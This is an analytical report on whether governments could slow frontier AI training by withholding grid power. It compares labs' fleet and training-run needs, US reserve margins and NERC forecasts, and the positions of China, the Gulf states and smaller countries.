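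These shares cover a year or more, but a run takes only part of a year, so it uses a larger share of the fleet's power while it lasts. OpenAI's $500 million was about 7 percent of the $6.8 billion it spent on computing in 2024. If it had all gone to one 100-day run, that run would have used about 27 percent of OpenAI's average daily computing. The same calculation gives 18 percent for 2025, assuming final runs still took a tenth of research spending.

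Spending is only a rough guide to electricity use. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, and idle chips draw less power, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of electricity than of spending.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It forecasts that the leading lab of 2027 will use about 20 percent of its computing for training runs, 20 percent for outside customers, 20 percent for generating training data and 35 percent for experiments. A 2 GW run in a 10 GW fleet is therefore a reasonable example, while the 4 GW runs of the five hypothetical labs would take an unusually large share of their fleets.

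### What a lab gives up to protect the run

If the hypothetical lab lost 5 GW, its 2 GW run would continue, but all its other work would have to fit into 3 GW instead of 8 GW.

Losing some power might have little effect on a lab. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A lab could schedule its work more tightly or limit its free service. Ostrovsky reports that over 90 percent of Americans who use AI use free chatbots, so a lab could turn away many users before it lost much subscription revenue.

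After that, the lab would have to refuse paying customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May 2026. At that rate, stopping all service for 100 days would cost about $12 billion, roughly twice what the company planned to spend on computing in the second quarter. A lab with patient investors might survive that, though many customers would move to a competitor and might not come back. Few labs would shut their entire business to finish one model, so most would probably slow the run before losing the full F − N.

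Cutting experiments does a lab less harm at first, since no customer notices. But labs use experiments to decide how to build the next model, including trial runs that reduce the risk of a failed final run. A lab that stopped them could finish its current run on time and then have no tested design for the next model. A state that took less than F − N could therefore still delay private AI, starting with the next model.

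Some of the other work can't stop, because the main run depends on it. Much of the later stage of training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Labs also use existing models to generate training data. If the hypothetical lab needed 2 GW to make data for its 2 GW run, N would be 4 GW, and the lab could lose 6 GW instead of 8 GW.

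### Which sites could take over the run

F − N is also correct only if the lab can use any of its power for the run. But a lab can serve its users from small, scattered data centers that would be of little use for frontier training.

Large sites are still scarce. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, more than New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. Only three other sites in the database have more than 600 MW. A run that needs 600 MW of IT power could fit at any of these five sites, but one that needs 2,000 MW would have to link several. Google already trains this way, but a lab that had never done it would need time to set up the connections.

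A lab may also use different kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia and Google chips for the rest. Software written for one kind of chip needs work before it runs well on another, so Anthropic couldn't simply combine all of these chips in a single run.

Labs also lack control over some of the chips that run their models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, using capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably can't redirect those chips to training, and its 1.9 GW probably doesn't include them. Anthropic's figures do include similar capacity, which made up roughly a tenth of its computing in 2025, so its usable fleet was a little smaller than the table shows.

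These limits matter most if the state knows which sites could host the run. If only 4 GW of the hypothetical lab's 10 GW is at suitable sites, the state could slow the 2 GW run by withholding just over 2 GW from those sites. It would still have to withhold more than 8 GW if it told the lab to reduce its total use and let the lab choose where.

Anthropic had more than 0.6 GW at New Carlisle in late 2025, about 45 percent of its estimated fleet. Disconnecting that campus would have left the company with around 0.8 GW. This was still more than a 0.3 GW run needed, but it was spread over several places and kinds of chips. If the run had been at New Carlisle, Anthropic would have had to move the latest saved copy of the model and restart elsewhere. OpenAI's computing was less concentrated, so the state would have had to disconnect more sites to have the same effect.

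### Letting the run take longer

A lab that has lost more than F − N can still finish the run by training more slowly. If a 100-day run loses half its power on day 50, the second half takes 100 days instead of 50, and the run finishes on day 150.

| Power the hypothetical lab loses | Power left | Power for other work | Length of the 2 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 GW | 8 GW | 100 days |
| 5 GW | 5 GW | 3 GW | 100 days |
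| 8 GW | 2 GW | none | 100 days |
| 9 GW | 1 GW | none | 200 days |
| 9.5 GW | 0.5 GW | none | 400 days |
| 9.6 GW | 0.4 GW | none | 500 days |

A 200-day run would be unusually long but plausible. EPRI lists runs of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 and 90 days for Meta's Llama 405B. The longest disclosed run for a recent large model was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

Labs avoid longer runs mainly because their rivals release new models every few months. Market pressure probably led OpenAI not to spend more time and compute on GPT-5, though a longer effort could have produced a larger training run.

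If a state cut every private lab's power, this reason would be weaker, because each lab's domestic competitors would slow down too. The labs would still have to worry about foreign labs and the government's own project.

The 14- to 15-month limit that EPRI cites would still apply, because even a lab with no rivals would do better to start later than to exceed it. A 100-day run reaches that limit when its power falls to a little under a quarter of what it needs. For the hypothetical lab, that means losing more than about 9.5 GW, rather than 8 GW. A loss between 8 and 9.5 GW would delay the model but wouldn't give the lab a good reason to abandon it.

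### What a freeze or a cut does to one run

A power freeze doesn't slow a run that is already under way, because the lab keeps F, which is by definition enough for N. The lab can even start larger runs by moving power from other work. If the hypothetical lab's largest run grew at the historical rate of 2.2 times a year, it would take about two years to go from 2 GW to the whole 10 GW. If the lab limited its largest run to half its fleet, the freeze would begin to restrict that growth after about 14 months.

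A power cut can affect a run the same day, but only if it is deep enough or hits the right sites. If OpenAI had 5.5 GW of IT power at the end of 2026 and was on track for 12 GW a year later, a freeze on new capacity would deny it 6.5 GW by the end of 2027 without slowing a run that needs 0.6 GW. Cutting 5 GW of its existing power would leave 0.5 GW, so a 100-day run would take 120 days even if OpenAI stopped everything else.

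While cutting power, the state would also have to keep OpenAI from getting new supply. Otherwise, the company could bring the run back to full speed by finding just 0.1 GW.

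## How large are these amounts beside US generation, reserve margins and new construction?

A 10 GW training run, near the middle of the forecasts for 2030, would use about 1 percent of the generating capacity that US grid planners count on at the summer peak. A national AI fleet of 100 GW would use about 9 percent. Most regions have spare capacity and add more every year, so the state would have to keep refusing to supply AI labs to keep power scarce for them.

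### One figure for peak demand

NERC divides North America into 23 areas. Fifteen cover the United States except Alaska and Hawaii, seven cover Canadian provinces from British Columbia to the Maritimes, and one covers northern Baja California in Mexico. Totals for all 23 areas are about 10% higher than those for the United States alone.

NERC's published totals also seem inconsistent. The trade publication Utility Dive gives NERC's forecast for the summer 2026 peak as about 865 GW. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) projects that the summer peak will rise by 224 GW over ten years, which Utility Dive reported as a 24 percent increase. That implies a starting point of about 933 GW, nearly 70 GW above the summer 2026 forecast.

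Two differences explain most of the gap. First, the 865 GW figure appears to leave out load that customers have agreed to cut when the grid is short. The area tables in NERC's summer assessment add up to 870 GW without that load and 908 GW with it. Second, the ten-year forecast relies on estimates that utilities submitted in July 2025. Its 2026 peak for Texas is 94.7 GW, compared with 83.2 GW in the summer assessment. Using the older Texas figure raises the 908 GW total to 919 GW, and 224 GW is 24 percent of that.

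| Summer 2026 | All 23 areas | 15 US areas |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 908 GW | 826 GW |
| Peak demand after agreed cuts | 870 GW | 790 GW |
| Peak-counted capacity | 1,174 GW | 1,066 GW |

The areas don't all peak in the same hour, so the demand totals are slightly too high. About 20 GW of the US capacity is power that areas expect to import, some of it from Canada.

Forecasts for Texas vary because nobody knows how quickly data centers will connect. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, once forecast a 112 GW peak for summer 2026, using utilities' estimates of large new loads. In April it expected 90.5 to 98 GW, according to Utility Dive. The 83.2 GW in NERC's assessment reflects large computing sites' low power use at past peaks. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by almost 29 GW, nearly three times the power of a 10 GW training run.

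### Why nameplate figures mislead

US developers added 53 GW of nameplate capacity in 2025, the most in any year since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). They planned to add 86 GW in 2026. Each figure is more than three times the 16 GW of a large training run, but about half of the planned capacity is solar, whose average output is well below its nameplate capacity.

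NERC counts the 30.5 GW of new solar for summer 2026 as only 16.4 GW at the peak, or 54 percent. Planners count on about 90 percent of new battery capacity and only about a fifth of wind capacity. Applying these shares to EIA's list, and counting gas plants in full, gives a rough estimate of how much the capacity planned for 2026 would add at the peak.

| Type | Planned for 2026 | Share counted at peak | Peak-counted capacity |
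|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 54% | 23 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | about 90% | 22 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | about 20% | 2 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | about 100% | 6 GW |
| All types | 86 GW | | about 54 GW |

Even 54 GW overstates the capacity available to data centers around the clock. A battery can supply power for a few hours before another plant has to recharge it. Solar panels contribute much less in winter, when demand often peaks in the dark. *Summer grid reliability improves over last year on paper* (2026), from the advocacy group Independent Women, cites an earlier NERC count in which 11 GW of new solar added only 1.2 GW at the winter peak. Gas plants can run day and night, but developers planned little more than 6 GW of them for 2026.

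According to NERC's summer assessment, new solar, battery, gas and wind plants added 39.4 GW of peak-counted capacity across its 23 areas in the year before summer 2026. The total increase was 58.5 GW, but the other 19 GW includes existing plants that became available again, such as nuclear reactors returning from long outages.

The same adjustment matters for the whole US fleet. In NERC's US areas, planners count on 34 GW from 163 GW of wind nameplate capacity and about 100 GW from 166 GW of solar. Counting wind, solar, batteries and river-dependent hydropower at full output would add about 210 GW to the total that planners count on at peak. Fuel-burning plants also produce less in hot weather, so total US nameplate capacity is probably close to 1,300 GW.

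Planners can't be certain of the capacity counted at peak either, because plants break down. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* that unavailable energy rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh at coal plants and 19.1 TWh at gas plants. The combined increase averages 6.7 GW over a year, more than five times what the New Carlisle campus needs.

### AI loads beside the national totals

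The 15 US areas have 276 GW more peak-counted capacity than they expect to need at the summer peak, a combined reserve margin of 35 percent. Planners want to keep about 118 GW of that for breakdowns and extreme weather. The other 158 GW is above their targets and is listed as spare in the table below.

| AI load | Share of peak-counted capacity (1,066 GW) | Share of peak demand (826 GW) | Share of spare reserves (158 GW) | Share of one year's new peak-counted capacity (39 GW) |
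|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW run | 0.4% | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 GW run | 0.9% | 1.2% | 6% | 25% |
| 16 GW run | 1.5% | 1.9% | 10% | 41% |
| 50 GW fleet | 4.7% | 6.1% | 32% | 127% |
| 100 GW fleet | 9.4% | 12.1% | 63% | 254% |

A single training run would be a small load for the country, even at the top of the forecast range. Supplying a 100 GW fleet from new plants alone would take all the new capacity built in about two and a half years at the recent pace.

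The 826 GW already includes operating AI data centers, so expanding today's fleet to 100 GW would take less than 100 GW of additional supply. But planners with a 15 percent target want 1.15 GW of capacity for every new gigawatt of demand, so 158 GW of spare reserves could support about 137 GW of new load.

The 158 GW is also a generous estimate because it is for the hour of highest demand on a summer day. In Texas, planners count on almost 30 GW of solar in that hour, but the grid is under most strain around 9 p.m., when solar panels produce nothing. The ten-year forecast includes much less Texas solar because it covers every hour in which the grid might run short. This is one reason its summer 2026 reserve margin for Texas is 28 percent, compared with 68 percent in the summer assessment. For MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, the margins are 11 and 31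 percent, though the two reports also use different targets.

With the ten-year forecast's margins and targets for 2026, the US areas would have about 107 GW of spare reserves instead of 158 GW. A 100 GW fleet would use almost all of the 107 GW, and would exceed it once planners added a reserve for the new load.

### Why regions matter more than the total

A data center can use only the electricity that power lines can deliver to it. The continental United States has three largely separate grids, in the East, the West and Texas. Texas counts on 0.02 GW of firm imports from its neighbors. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, can import less than 2 percent as much power as the plants in its region can generate.

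NERC's summer assessment shows how unevenly spare capacity is spread. Peak demand in the table below is net of agreed cuts, and the last column shows the margin left in a severe combination of high demand, breakdowns and low plant output.

| Area | Peak demand | Reserve margin | Target | Capacity above target | Margin in extreme conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM (Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | 149 GW | 26% | 19% | 11 GW | 4% |
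| MISO (Midwest to Louisiana) | 119 GW | 31% | 15% | 19 GW | 4% |
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 78 GW | 68% | 14% | 42 GW | 20% |
| SPP (central plains) | 55 GW | 27% | 10% | 9 GW | 4% |
| New York | 30 GW | 34% | 15% | 6 GW | 8% |
| New England | 25 GW | 14% | 13% | 0.3 GW | −1% |
| Southeast (four areas) | 184 GW | 27% | 15% | 22 GW | 6% to 25% |
| West (five areas) | 151 GW | 46% | 10% to 15% | 48 GW | 9% to 25% |

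Texas and the West have more than half of the country's spare reserves, and New England has almost none. Planners in PJM want nearly 1.19 GW of capacity for each gigawatt of demand, so its 11 GW of spare reserves could support about 9.5 GW of new load, less than one 10 GW training run would need.

The largest AI sites are already spread over several of these areas. New Carlisle gets its power from PJM, OpenAI's Abilene site is in ERCOT, and Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Wisconsin campus are in MISO. If regulators refused new connections only in PJM, a lab could build its next campus in Texas or Arizona. A limit covering only Texas would close off the area with the most spare capacity but leave more than 100 GW elsewhere.

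A region can also have plenty of power in total but too little where companies want to build. NERC warns that far western Texas could run short when demand is high, the wind is weak and the sun is down, because transmission lines can't bring in enough power from the rest of the state. In MISO, limited transmission between north and south has long restricted how much power each can send the other. A state that wants to hold back a particular campus therefore has to know how much power the local lines can carry.

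### The shortages NERC expects by 2030

NERC's ten-year forecast puts PJM, MISO and ERCOT at high risk of shortages before the end of the decade. NERC calls an area high-risk if it expects customers to lose power for more than 2.4 hours a year or more than 0.002 percent of demand to go unserved, or if the area misses its official reliability targets.

| Area | High risk from | Reserve margin, 2026 | Reserve margin, 2030 | Target, 2030 | Expected shortage in 2029 | Average size of shortage |
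|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 2029 | 30% | 14% | 26% | 10 hours | 6.8 GW |
| MISO | 2028 | 11% | 4% | 9% | 7 hours | 4.8 GW |
| ERCOT | 2029 | 28% | 30% | 14% | 4 hours | 4.7 GW |

The last column is the energy shortage NERC expects in each area in 2029, divided by the number of hours of shortage it expects. The shortages are brief but large. In PJM they fall mostly on winter mornings and evenings, when equipment can freeze and gas supplies can fail.

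ERCOT's margin stays above its target because planners assume they can switch off new data centers and other large loads in an emergency. They count on 53 GW of such cuts by 2030. Even with these cuts, the ten-year forecast shows shortages on cold winter days and, by 2029, on summer evenings. Planners may also be overestimating the cuts available. For summer 2026, the forecast figure for Texas was 13.3 GW, but the figure in the later summer assessment was only 5.1 GW.

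If the areas' 2030 margins applied to summer 2026 demand, PJM would be about 18 GW short of its target and MISO about 5 GW short. Other areas would have surpluses, leaving about 36 GW of spare reserves nationwide, a third of the 2026 figure. Demand in 2030 will probably be higher, which would make the shortfalls larger.

Data centers account for most of the growth behind these forecasts. PJM expects its summer peak to grow by 56 GW, to 210 GW, by 2035. ERCOT's forecast includes 45 GW of large new loads by 2030, about half of them data centers. If a state refused to connect those data centers, much of the expected shortage would not occur. The forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a shortage would stall AI training without the state withholding power.

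#### Does NERC undercount new power plants?

The consulting firm Grid Strategies argues that NERC's forecasts are too pessimistic. Brooks (2026), in *Review of NERC’s 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*, found that NERC had projected falling capacity for seven years in a row, while actual capacity rose each year. NERC forecast demand well and fossil-fuel capacity to within about 3 percent. The error was in its forecasts of new plants, mainly solar, wind and batteries.

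Brooks blames NERC's rule for deciding which projects to include. The rule counts future plants that have signed agreements to connect to the grid but leaves out those still in the later stages of study, although many of them eventually connect. Brooks estimated how many would connect from past withdrawal rates and halved the figure for projects without agreements. On that basis, US capacity in summer 2026 would exceed peak demand by 45 percent, compared with 35 percent in NERC's tables. Spare reserves would be about 237 GW. New England's margin would rise from 14 to 18 percent, and the Northwest's from 27 to 42 percent.

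Grid Strategies wrote the review for four environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, which favor renewable power. But anyone can check the seven years of forecasts against what companies built, and the forecasts always erred in the same direction, which is a good reason to expect more capacity than NERC projects. The correction helps least with PJM's greatest weakness, shortages on dark winter mornings, when solar panels produce little power.

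NERC identifies projects that came too late to include in its calculations. A fast-track program in MISO could add more than 20 GW of capacity counted toward peak demand by summer 2030, and NERC says MISO's reserves would then meet their target. PJM has added 8.3 GW of likely projects since it submitted its data, although local opposition, permitting and equipment shortages are delaying many of them.

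#### Recent seasons were better than expected

NERC's outlook for summer 2026 was much less worrying than its ten-year forecast. All 23 areas had enough capacity for normal conditions, and NERC flagged four places as vulnerable to extreme heat, down from six a year earlier. New solar panels and batteries had outpaced demand, and data centers were connecting more slowly than planned. FERC's *2026 Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026), by staff at the federal energy regulator, also found adequate supplies for normal conditions, but possible problems under extreme conditions in New England, western Texas and the Northwest. Analysts cited in Larson's *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (2026) called the improvement temporary because they expect data center demand to catch up by 2030.

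In November 2026, NERC also found the grid somewhat better prepared for the coming winter than for the last one, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026). For 2025–26, NERC had expected peak demand to rise by 20 GW and supply by only 9.4 GW, according to Utility Dive. Parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could still run short this winter in extreme weather if pipelines or power lines reached their limits.

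PJM (2026) expects 182.4 GW of operational capacity this winter, against a record peak of about 147.5 GW and 3.2 GW of exports. That leaves nearly 32 GW before accounting for breakdowns, but PJM warns that its margins are tightening as demand grows faster than supply.

### Room for data centers that can pause

Most of the time, the grid has far more spare capacity than its reserve margin. US plants generated an average of about 505 GW in 2025. Even in July, a record month, the average was only 600 GW. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand in the few highest hours, so many plants run at low output or stand idle for the rest of the year.

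Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the country could use this idle capacity to serve 76 GW of new demand, without building plants to meet a higher peak, if the new customers accepted cuts equal to 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly use. For a data center that would otherwise run at full power all year, that equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown. In practice the cuts would often be partial and spread over more hours.

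The estimate assumes that the new load is constant except during the cuts, and that existing plants can serve it whenever total demand is below the peak levels each grid has already handled. It leaves out limits on local power lines, so 76 GW is a rough measure of what the plants could support and doesn't show where data centers could connect now. The reserve margin would stay about the same because the new customers would cut their use at the peak.

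Cuts totaling 22 hours would delay an AI lab only slightly. Even if all of them fell within a single 100-day training run, the run would finish about a day late. The lab could avoid most of that delay by pausing other work at the same site, or by using batteries and backup generators. The offer is attractive to grid operators too. In PJM's forecast for 2029, data centers could cover the average shortage by giving up about 7 GW for ten hours, though the worst hours would require more.

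### Keeping power scarce

These figures make it less likely that a state could hold labs back by letting the grid run out of power. The 76 GW in the Duke estimate is nearly twice what all the world's AI data centers need today. Spare reserves could supply still more, at least in Texas and the West. Labs have trouble getting power mainly because grid connections, power lines and equipment take years to put in place, and those delays shrink as utilities catch up.

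The state would have to refuse connections that the grid could support, in every region with spare capacity. That is much harder to defend than refusing them because of a real shortage. In August 2026, Texas could tell data center developers that it was protecting its grid. A state that turned away a customer willing to switch off at every peak in demand would need another explanation, and utilities with idle plants would lobby for permission to sell the power.

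Each year of a power freeze would add to the surplus. In the year before summer 2026, peak demand across NERC's areas rose by 11 GW, while new plants alone added 39 GW of capacity counted toward meeting peak demand. If AI demand stopped growing, developers would cancel some projects, but many plants under construction would still open. The federal government has also been trying to increase supply. Since 2025 it has used emergency orders to keep available six older power plants that together have 3.4 GW of summer capacity. A policy of keeping power scarce would work against those orders unless it applied only to AI labs.

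A power cut could also destabilize the grid, because supply and demand have to balance from one second to the next. NERC describes two incidents, one in the Eastern grid and one in Texas, in which about 1.5 GW of demand disappeared suddenly. In the Eastern case, the load was mostly data centers that switched to backup power after a disturbance, and the grid's frequency and voltage rose too high. Cutting off 5 GW of AI computing without warning would remove more than three times as much demand. Grid operators would want to reduce the load in stages, which would give a lab time to save its partly trained model and move the run to another site.

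## How does the answer change in China, the Gulf and smaller countries?

A government can refuse electricity only to data centers on its own territory, so its leverage over frontier training depends on how much of the world's AI computing it hosts, as well as on the size of its grid. The United States hosts about three-quarters of that computing. Disconnecting every AI chip in Germany would barely slow any leading lab.

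### Where the world's AI computing is

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts the US share at around 75 percent in 2025 and the European Union's at below 5 percent. Europe's publicly reported large AI sites together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle campus. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major site known to be operating.

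China's share of the world's AI computing depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that builds on AI 2027's, puts it at about 11 percent by power but only about 5 percent in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. If chips outside China are all about equally efficient, the United States has roughly 70 percent of the power, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world 14 percent. With about 40 GW operating or ready to operate worldwide, those shares come to about 28 GW in the United States and 4.5 GW in China.

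The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all American. A slightly earlier version had a Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, in fifth place with 473 MW of IT power.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, which also limits the data on more than 500 machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Chinese companies rent computing abroad equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and a projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. If China holds 5% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, it has about another 1 million at home. Beijing could then cut off every AI data center in China and still leave Chinese companies with around half of their computing.

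### China has plenty of power and too few chips

China had 4,010 GW of generating capacity at the end of May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is about three times the US total. Xinhua's *China's installed power capacity sees steady expansion* (2025) put capacity at 3,790 GW the previous November, up 17.1 percent in a year. China therefore added about 550 GW in those twelve months and another 220 GW in the next six.

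Much of this is nameplate capacity from solar and wind. Developers installed 253 GW of solar and 70 GW of wind in the first ten months of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025). If Chinese planners counted the same shares of solar and wind capacity toward peak demand as NERC does for new American plants, these additions would count for about 150 GW, still nearly four times what all new plants added across NERC's areas in the year before summer 2026.

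China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5 percent more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The average load was about 1,180 GW, and the increase averaged 56 GW, more than all the world's AI data centers could draw today. A country that can meet that much new demand in a year is unlikely to run short of power for AI by accident, though a city or province still could. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the power buildout as a way for China to narrow the American lead.

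Estimates of Chinese data centers' electricity use differ by a factor of almost two. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* gives the International Data Center Authority's figure of 74 TWh, compared with 256 TWh for the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts China at 140 TWh in 2024. Even the higher figure is 1.4 percent of China's electricity consumption, while data centers use about 6 percent of American electricity.

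#### Refusing power would be easier to order

State-owned companies run China's grid, so the central government could stop new connections without persuading dozens of private utilities and state regulators. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia already pay up to half of a data center's electricity bill if it uses domestic chips, according to a blog post by the technology company NineTwoThree. Officials could also make a grid connection conditional on cooperation with a state AI project.

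To disconnect all of its AI computing, China would have to withhold only about 4.5 GW, or 0.4 percent of its average load.

#### What Horinger shows about chips

Chips limit Chinese labs more than power does. Nvidia can't legally sell them its best products, and Huawei, the leading domestic supplier, can't make enough substitutes. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much hardware the building could run.

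Four finished buildings at Huawei's Horinger site have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power, and three of them are operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is in use and puts the site's current IT power at 170 MW. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. They based the estimate on Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into use four months after they are sold.

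That was about 7 percent of the computing at Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100 equivalents, so Horinger's share is now between 5 and 6 percent. Horinger gets only about 480 H100 equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei's present chips would take 3.1 GW. China could supply that much power, which is less than 0.3 percent of its average load, but there aren't enough chips. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and together they would provide less than half of Colossus 2's computing.

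Huawei's output will grow, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

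The Chinese lab DeepSeek is building a site of roughly 1 GW in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 and plans to use them for inference, not training.

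A small amount of computing can still be enough to train a frontier model. If Horinger matched xAI's rate per H100 in training Grok 3, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size of many of Anthropic's 2026 models, in about 37 days. Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower. But *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) judges Chinese models level with those of the G7 and its partners, even though those countries dominate in chips and cloud computing. China's 5 percent of the world's computing therefore understates its share of frontier training.

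Inefficient chips also make Chinese labs more vulnerable to a power cut. The run's requirement N is about 2.5 times as large for the same computing, and the fleet F is smaller, so the state can slow the run by withholding less power. To stretch the 37-day run beyond 14 months, the state would have to cut Horinger to about 15 MW. It would also have to watch at least two other sites, because Cottier and Bye found that VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

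### One campus on a small grid

The United Arab Emirates has announced 5 GW of AI data centers. The country's peak demand is very roughly 25 to 30 GW, so a 5 GW campus running at full power would raise that peak by between a sixth and a fifth. Electricity demand in the Middle East grew by nearly 4 percent in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. At that pace the Emirates' peak would rise by about 1 GW a year, so the campus would equal about five years of ordinary growth.

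A load that large needs its own new power plants, so the Emirati government could hold the campus back by not building them. But it has little reason to, because it wants to attract AI companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center there takes about 22 months from approval to operation, the shortest time among the ten countries they studied. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the Gulf states together could account for 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips. That growth depends on chip deals with the US government, which could therefore stop a Gulf project without restricting its electricity. War could also delay a project, and Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's site in the Emirates.

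The United Kingdom has a larger grid but faces a similar problem. Epoch AI (2025) found that 30 GW equals 5 percent of the average load in the United States, 2.5 percent in China and 90 percent in the UK, which implies a British average of about 33 GW. Demand reaches about 45 GW on a cold winter evening, and a 5 GW campus would add 11 percent to that.

| Country | Generating capacity | Yearly additions | AI power, late 2026 | 10 GW run as share of peak demand |
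|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,300 GW | 53 GW in 2025, 86 GW planned for 2026 | about 28 GW | 1.2% |
| China | 4,010 GW | about 550 GW in the year to November 2025, 220 GW in the next six months | about 4.5 GW | less than 0.9% |
| United Kingdom | roughly 110 GW | a few GW | probably under 1 GW | about 22% |
| United Arab Emirates | roughly 50 GW | a few GW | probably under 1 GW | 33% to 40% |

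The British and Emirati figures are rounder and less certain than the others. China's percentage is an upper limit because it is based on average load, which must be lower than peak demand.

A training run that adds 10 percent to a country's peak demand would use up most or all of a typical reserve margin, so 10 percent is a reasonable threshold for a national-scale load. A 10 GW run would exceed that threshold in any country with a peak below 100 GW. Epoch AI gives peaks of 19 GW for the Netherlands and 7 GW for New Zealand, so the same run would equal more than half of Dutch peak demand and exceed New Zealand's.

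Under the middle estimate, the largest run would cross the 10 percent line almost immediately in New Zealand, in spring 2028 in the Netherlands, later that year in the Emirates and in spring 2029 in the UK. Under the low estimate, the run would still be below the Dutch line at the start of 2030. It would not come close to the line in the United States or China under any of the estimates.

Small countries can therefore refuse a frontier training run for a valid reason, which is that their grids can't support one. But this gives them little leverage, since few labs would have chosen to train there.

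### What a coalition would have to include

The United States alone could cover most of the world's AI computing. Adding European allies would raise that share by only about five percentage points.

| Countries refusing power | Share of AI computing now | Share of AI power now | Forecast share of AI power, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| United States and Europe | 80% | 75% | 74% |
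| United States, Europe and China | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| Europe and China only | 10% | 16% | 20% |

The last column uses Europe 2031's forecast. The shares are more useful than the scenario's total of about 370 GW, which is hard to reconcile with more cautious projections. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centers, including those that don't run AI, will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW.

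A coalition that covered most of the world's computing would still not be able to stop frontier runs. If the United States, Europe and China all refused power, the remaining 14 percent of computing would come to about 5.6 GW, more than seven times the middle estimate for a run at the start of 2027. Those chips are spread over many countries and owners, so no lab could easily assemble them all. But Nusajaya, in Malaysia, has 473 MW of IT power, which is more than enough for a run at the low estimate, so a coalition that wanted to block such runs would already need Malaysia.

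A coalition to withhold power would need more members by 2030. Companies and governments have announced almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The largest single projects in the Emirates, India, South Korea and Canada range from 2.4 to 5 GW. Many of the announced projects may never be finished, but any one of these four could supply the 1.8 GW that the low estimate gives for a training run at the start of 2030. Most of the sites depend on American chips, so the United States could use export controls to make up for some of the missing members. Export controls would not work on Huawei's sites, so China would still have to join.

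Each country would also have a strong reason to stay out of the coalition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. A country outside the coalition could therefore charge labs twice the American price and still attract them, and it could charge more as more countries refused to supply them.

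## How quickly could labs replace the power they were denied?

If a state cut off grid power to private labs in the United States at the start of 2027, the labs could probably replace 2 to 8 GW within a year. Most of that would come from on-site power plants that data center companies have already ordered, and the rest from sites abroad. Labs could also link many smaller sites for one training run, but only if the state left those sites connected to the grid.

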